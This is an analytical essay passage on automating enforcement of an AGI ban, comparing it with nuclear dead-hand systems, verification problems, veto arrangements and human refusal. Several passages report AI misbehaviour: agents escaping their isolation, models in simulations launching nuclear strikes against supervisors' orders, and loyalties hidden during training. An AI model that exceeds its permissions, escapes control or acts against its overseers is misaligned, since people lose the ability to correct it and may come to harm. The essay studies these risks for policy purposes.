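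Prevention has nuclear precedents, although MAD is not one of them. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work, the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's programme, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. In each case people picked the target in advance and had plenty of time. The results were modest. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached, and North Korea built its bomb anyway. In tabletop exercises described in MIRI's essay, the American and Chinese teams regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed both sides but did not stop them.

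If sabotage mostly delays the danger, then wrongly refusing to carry it out does less harm than it first seems. The refusal loses some months of extra time, and the value of those months depends entirely on what other people would have done with them. Someone who expects an attack to end the danger for good, or who has a plan for using the months, could reasonably judge the refusal to be more harmful.

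Prevention also pushes states to act early. A leader with missiles safely at sea could ignore a doubtful warning, but one who fears a rival's ASI cannot expect to recover from waiting too long. AI Frontiers describes the resulting spiral, in which each side expects the other to attack on suspicion and so has a reason to do it first. Mazarr and two RAND colleagues called the likely result a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". The inability to recover from waiting too long makes a wrong refusal to strike more harmful, but it would also create more occasions for a wrong strike.

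### Minutes and weeks

A training run leaves far more time for a decision than a missile's flight, unless AI progress becomes very fast. The argument that it could depends on what Hendrycks and Khoja call an intelligence recursion, in which AIs do AI research with no human involvement and each generation builds the next. They say most projections put the time from there to ASI at months to years. David Abecassis, whose argument they were answering, thinks it could take days to weeks, and Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* allowed for a takeoff in minutes or hours. Nobody has seen a full recursion, so these are all forecasts.

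The time available to respond starts at detection, which can come late. AI Frontiers gives the example of DeepSeek's R1 model of January 2025, which surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. The Chinese company built it for much less money than comparable American models cost. A project could use up most of a comfortable six-month window before anyone noticed it.

Even so, very fast progress is a weaker argument for an enforcing AI than it looks, because a project that moves too fast for humans to decide also leaves the AI little time to make a well-founded decision. If a project went from ordinary to superhuman in two days, the enforcing AI would be trying to sabotage a system that was overtaking the abilities its builders had given it. To have much chance, it would need to act near the beginning, when there was least evidence that anything unusual was happening.

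MIRI recommends moving the red line back to the manufacture of advanced chips and their concentration in data centres, and accepts that this would delay some of AI's benefits. Because chip factories take years to build, a government that drew the line there would seldom need to decide quickly, but it would have to persuade other governments to give up much more.

### What counts as proof

No AGI project would give early evidence as clear as the explosions that Perimeter waited for, and critics of MAIM have focused mostly on this point. In one example from AI Frontiers, American analysts see China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service and mistake this for a sprint to superintelligence. *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, an essay from West Point's Modern War Institute that is otherwise favorable to the nuclear comparison, lists the difficulty of seeing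 when a rival crosses a threshold among the first limits of the analogy.

Inspection may always be harder for AI than for nuclear technology. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why in a paper collected in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025). Nuclear technology occupies a narrow niche with visible infrastructure. Military and civilian AI are often functionally identical, so an inspector would have to look into a country's military and commercial secrets to tell them apart.

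A 1987 treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but allowed the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons that their warheads gave off (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026, *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*). There is no comparable measurement for an AI model, and methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet good enough to convince experts who disagree.

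Defenders of MAIM answer that deterrence can work without precise lines. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that American generals have threatened a nuclear response to a devastating cyberattack without specifying how devastating, and that no rival has tested the threshold. Much of the law also depends on vague words like "reasonable". Delaney adds that no published rule specifies which incursion would get a Russian jet shot down over a NATO country, and that Russia is probably more cautious as a result.

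Ambiguity about the threshold works as long as people make the decision, because somebody will look at the case when it comes up, as a judge does with "reasonable". An enforcing AI would settle beforehand which actions cross the line. If it followed a fixed threshold, a rival could learn the threshold and approach it in small steps, which deterrence theorists call salami slicing. If it relied on a learned sense of what looked dangerous, neither the rival nor the government that deployed it could predict where the line was.

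The nuclear comparison holds better for narrow rules. Inspectors who reach an unmonitored cluster can count its chips and compare the total with the limit in the MIRI draft. Getting inspectors to the cluster is harder. MIRI points out a circularity in the MAIM proposal. States would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they would need the inspections to know when sabotage is justified.

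### Steps that can be undone

No one can recall a launched missile, but most of what an enforcing AI might do is easier to undo. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want states to escalate in steps, and Delaney lists the steps in order: cyberattacks on training runs, unattributed sabotage, assassinations of leading researchers, missile strikes on data centres, and finally nuclear attacks on AI infrastructure or on electronics across a whole country. Starting with the lowest step leaves room to correct a mistake, and an early step can show the other side what will not be tolerated.

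The target of a cyberattack on a training run may not see the attack as limited. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. The target could make an irreversible decision to launch missiles over a corrupted training run that a developer with backups could restore.

A machine might also be harder to call off than a bomber crew. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) compares AI deterrence to nuclear security, where there is always someone who doesn't get the word. In an automated system, a copy of the software could miss the order to stand down. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) imagines states that write their defence policies directly into drone fleets to look tough during negotiations. One boundary violation sets off an automatic response, which crosses a deeper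 boundary on the other side, and leaders who want to stop the exchange fear looking weak. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how likely such a cascade is. But it includes a problem that a ladder of reversible steps leaves out, which is that undoing a step hurts a leader politically at home even when it is technically easy.

*Against racing to AGI* leaves open whether deterrence or an unrestrained race carries the higher risk of nuclear escalation, and no one else has a convincing answer either.

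### An opponent who hides

Nuclear false alarms came from faulty chips, sunlight reflected off clouds, test data and a lost letter giving notice of a rocket launch. No known alarm came from an enemy trying to fool the sensors, although NORAD worried about sabotage. Countries had little reason to fake an attack, since one planning a first strike would have wanted to hide it and any other would have wanted to avoid looking like an attacker.

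A developer breaking a ban would try to hide for months and could choose its methods after studying the monitor. An AI Frontiers article predicts that states will spread false information to make their own progress look slower, possibly with AI's help. Neither Cold War false alarm rates nor tests of the monitor on innocent sites would help predict how often such deception would work.

Evidence could also be faked to incriminate a rival. In the Cold War, hardly anyone could gain by making one superpower appear to attack the other. Under an AGI ban with automatic enforcement, a company could gain a lot by making a competitor's data centre look illegal, and so could a state that wanted two rivals to fight. Wildeford and Delaney warn that advanced AI could imitate another country's coding style and patterns of communication. Planted evidence can fool a human official too, but it has to do more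 than match the trigger conditions, because the official may ask who benefits from the accusation.

Large AI projects, however, are hard to hide. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that developers cannot easily bury them. Attempts at concealment also leave traces, such as shell companies that buy transformers. These arguments are strong for the largest projects but weaken each year as the computation needed for a given capability falls. *Against racing to AGI* predicts that any deterrence regime will be temporary for this reason.

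### Fixed logic and learned judgment

Perimeter's launch conditions could have fit on an index card. People can list beforehand the ways such simple rules fail, and Khromov's remark about a single stray explosion shows how easily someone could find a gap by reading them. An AI trained on data has no such written rules to check. It might notice that five missiles make an odd first strike, as Petrov did, but it might also treat identical evidence differently on two days, as the language models did in the wargame benchmark.

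*Out of the Loop Again* suggests that better AI might reduce both false alarms and missed attacks in nuclear warning, whereas moving a threshold reduces one by increasing the other. It also notes that AI might absorb the biases of its programmers and their societies. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) adds that AI can perform poorly outside its training data, be vulnerable to inputs crafted by an enemy, and reason in ways that people cannot inspect. It recommends banning AI from nuclear launch decisions even when a human supervises.

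Designers could combine a learned model that searches for violations, where flexibility helps, with a short fixed rule that limits what happens next. The rule might, for instance, let the system suspend an account but require a signature for anything more. Much of the safety of the Soviet procedure came from a rule of this sort. But such a rule would do little against a model that could get around it, as OpenAI's agents got around their isolation in July 2026.

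### If nobody is left to ask

The best justification for Perimeter was that the people authorized to decide might be dead or unreachable. It does not apply when officials are only slow or reluctant, because they are still alive and reachable.

One real equivalent would be an attack on the enforcers. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider a world in which AI-guided drones could assassinate a president. They expect frightened states to give more people the authority to launch, or to build new dead hands that fire automatically unless someone regularly cancels the launch. They call such measures extraordinarily dangerous. A violator of an AGI ban could kill the inspectors or cut their communications before its final training run, and so could a rogue AI.

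By the time a violator could silence governments all over the world, it might be too late for an enforcing AI to stop it as well. The risk of decapitation therefore justifies automated enforcement only in a narrow range of cases, where the violator can silence those governments but cannot defeat a machine they built earlier. Such cases can't be ruled out, but they are a much smaller part of the problem than decapitation was for Soviet planners, who by the mid-1980s were about seven minutes from American missiles in West Germany.

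For those cases, the hardware locks that need several countries' approval would be a gentler kind of dead hand. Killing the officials would shut down the licensed chips instead of freeing the violator, so nobody would gain by it, and the machine would never have to attack anything. If communications failed, Goldstein and Salib's dead hand would launch and start a war, whereas the locks would cause an outage. The outage could still be very serious if hospitals and power grids depended on the chips, and the locks would do nothing about smuggled chips without them.

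### Two reasons to want someone who can refuse

Petrov's judgment was valuable because the machine was wrong, but people also refuse orders that are wrong even when the facts are right. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law, and various military commanders refused to cooperate or stalled. According to Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, their refusal probably prevented something much worse. A better sensor would not have helped, because nobody was mistaken about what the president wanted.

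*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) makes the general argument that people who seize power have always needed the cooperation of many others, above all soldiers, any of whom could refuse. AI that does the work of soldiers and officials removes that need. The paper raises concerns about AI systems loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties planted during training, and a handful of people having exclusive access to the strongest AI.

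An enforcing AI would be tempting to abuse because it could monitor and shut down every large data centre, and much of a modern economy runs in them. A government that controlled its target list could cut off a newspaper's servers or a rival party's, or cripple a foreign competitor, and record the action as a response to a suspected breach of the ban. Secrecy makes such abuse hard to expose. Forethought notes that legislatures often lack access to military and intelligence work, and that contracts often require AI companies to keep no data on how governments use their models.

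A person who can refuse to act can catch a monitor's errors and block wrongful orders. A more accurate monitor reduces the need for someone to catch errors, but accuracy does nothing to stop a wrongful order. Someone who chooses which findings to act on can do more harm with a perfect monitor than with a poor one. An argument that a machine has become reliable enough to need no human veto therefore addresses at most one of the two reasons for having one.

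### Refusers who fail

Reviewers who can refuse to enforce can also be slow, deceived, bribed or wrong. A hidden AGI project might have billions of dollars and need only one sympathetic reviewer. Some reviewers would believe that ASI is harmless, or that their own country should have it first. A reviewer who sees forged approvals may, with a clear conscience, refuse to act against a real violator.

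Having several reviewers helps, but the best voting rule depends on which failure is the greater concern. Suppose five reviewers act independently. In one case, a real project has tried to corrupt them, and each has a 5% chance of being bribed or fooled. In the other, a leader has ordered a strike on an innocent opponent, and each reviewer has a 50% chance of going along with it.

| Who must approve a strike | Chance that the real project escapes | Chance that the wrongful strike goes ahead |
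|---|---|---|
| One reviewer alone | 5% | 50% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 50% |
| Four of five | 2% | 19% |
| All five | 23% | 3% |

The percentages for each reviewer are invented, but the conflict between the last two columns is real, and designers would have to choose. Requiring four of five reviewers to agree is better than a single reviewer on both counts, which is a good reason not to rely on one heroic officer. However, all the figures assume that the reviewers decide independently, and a leader who appoints all five can arrange for them to agree. Appointing them from several countries would make that much harder, but it would also make it more likely that one of them was protecting a project at home.

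### Could the AI itself refuse?

Some developers want their models to take over part of this role. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters. It tells Claude not to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. Claude may object openly and decline, but it should not lie to the people overseeing it, sabotage their work or resist being shut down. OpenAI's Model Spec, reorganised in October 2026, puts more weight on faithfulness to human intent, within firm limits that OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight.

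Forethought is interested in a related proposal, "law-following AI", in which government systems would learn to obey the law and not just instructions. It lists open questions, such as which laws the AI should follow and how it should judge whether an act is likely to be illegal. These questions would be hard to answer for the pre-emptive bombing of data centres under international law.

An AI's refusal is weaker than a commander's in one respect, because whoever holds the model can retrain it. Yoon could not have changed his officers' consciences overnight, but a government with its own copy of a model might train the objection out and try again. Anthropic's constitution covers only the company's general-access models, so a specialised model that a government bought for enforcement could follow different rules. Identical copies of one model would also tend to refuse or obey together.

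Published norms are also only a statement of intent. Claude models have had mixed results in tests by the UK AI Security Institute and by Vaid. Neither set of tests involved an order from a government claiming to be preventing extinction, which is the hardest sort of order to recognise as wrongful.

An AI that can disobey orders to prevent a wrong may also disobey them to commit one. Fujimoto and Benz cite a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues in which some models in simulations launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's commands. One way to limit this risk is to let the AI decline to act but never act without permission or resist an order to stop. Its refusals could then do harm only by letting a real project continue, and officials could still send people instead.

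AI may be more useful for recording misuse than for refusing to take part in it. Forethought points out that AI systems produce records as they work and often reason in text, which other systems can scan for suspicious behavior and pass on to courts or legislative committees. A leader planning to misuse an enforcing AI would then have to worry about those records, if someone outside the leader's control kept them.

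### Five arrangements

The nuclear record offers a rough precedent for most of the ways of dividing the decision between people and an AI.

| Arrangement | Closest nuclear precedent | What went well or badly |
|---|---|---|
| **Reporting only.** The AI informs people, who investigate and decide | NORAD, which judged warnings but commanded no bombers or missiles | The separation helped to contain the alarms of 1979 and 1980 |
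| **Human authorisation.** The AI recommends an act and waits for approval | An American president deciding on launch on warning | Nobody has used it; a deadline of minutes could make approval a formality |
| **Human veto within a set time.** The AI acts unless someone stops it | Bombers that took off on warning and could return | A partial match, because bombers needed a further order to attack |
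| **Arming by humans in advance.** Leaders switch on the AI's authority for a period | Perimeter after the preliminary command | It let leaders wait, but the last crew could stop a launch only by disobeying |
| **Full autonomy.** The AI acts with no human decision or veto | The Soviet automatic trigger | The evidence suggests that the military rejected it |

The veto arrangement in the third row has the least nuclear support. American bomber crews had standing orders to turn back unless they received a further command to attack, whereas under the veto arrangement the attack goes ahead unless someone objects. The nearest match in practice is the Patriot battery that fired on a friendly aircraft in 2003, when it was in automatic mode and its launchers became ready. A veto period might still suit account suspensions, because an appeal can repair the damage from a missed deadline. For sabotage,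 designers could copy the bomber orders and have the order lapse unless someone renews it.

A system can also move down the table without anyone deciding to move it, if officials approve actions or renew arming orders out of habit. Agencies could detect habitual approval by adding invented cases against innocent sites to the reviewers' queue and counting how many they reject. If reviewers approve nearly all of them, they are no longer making the decisions that the written procedure assigns to them.
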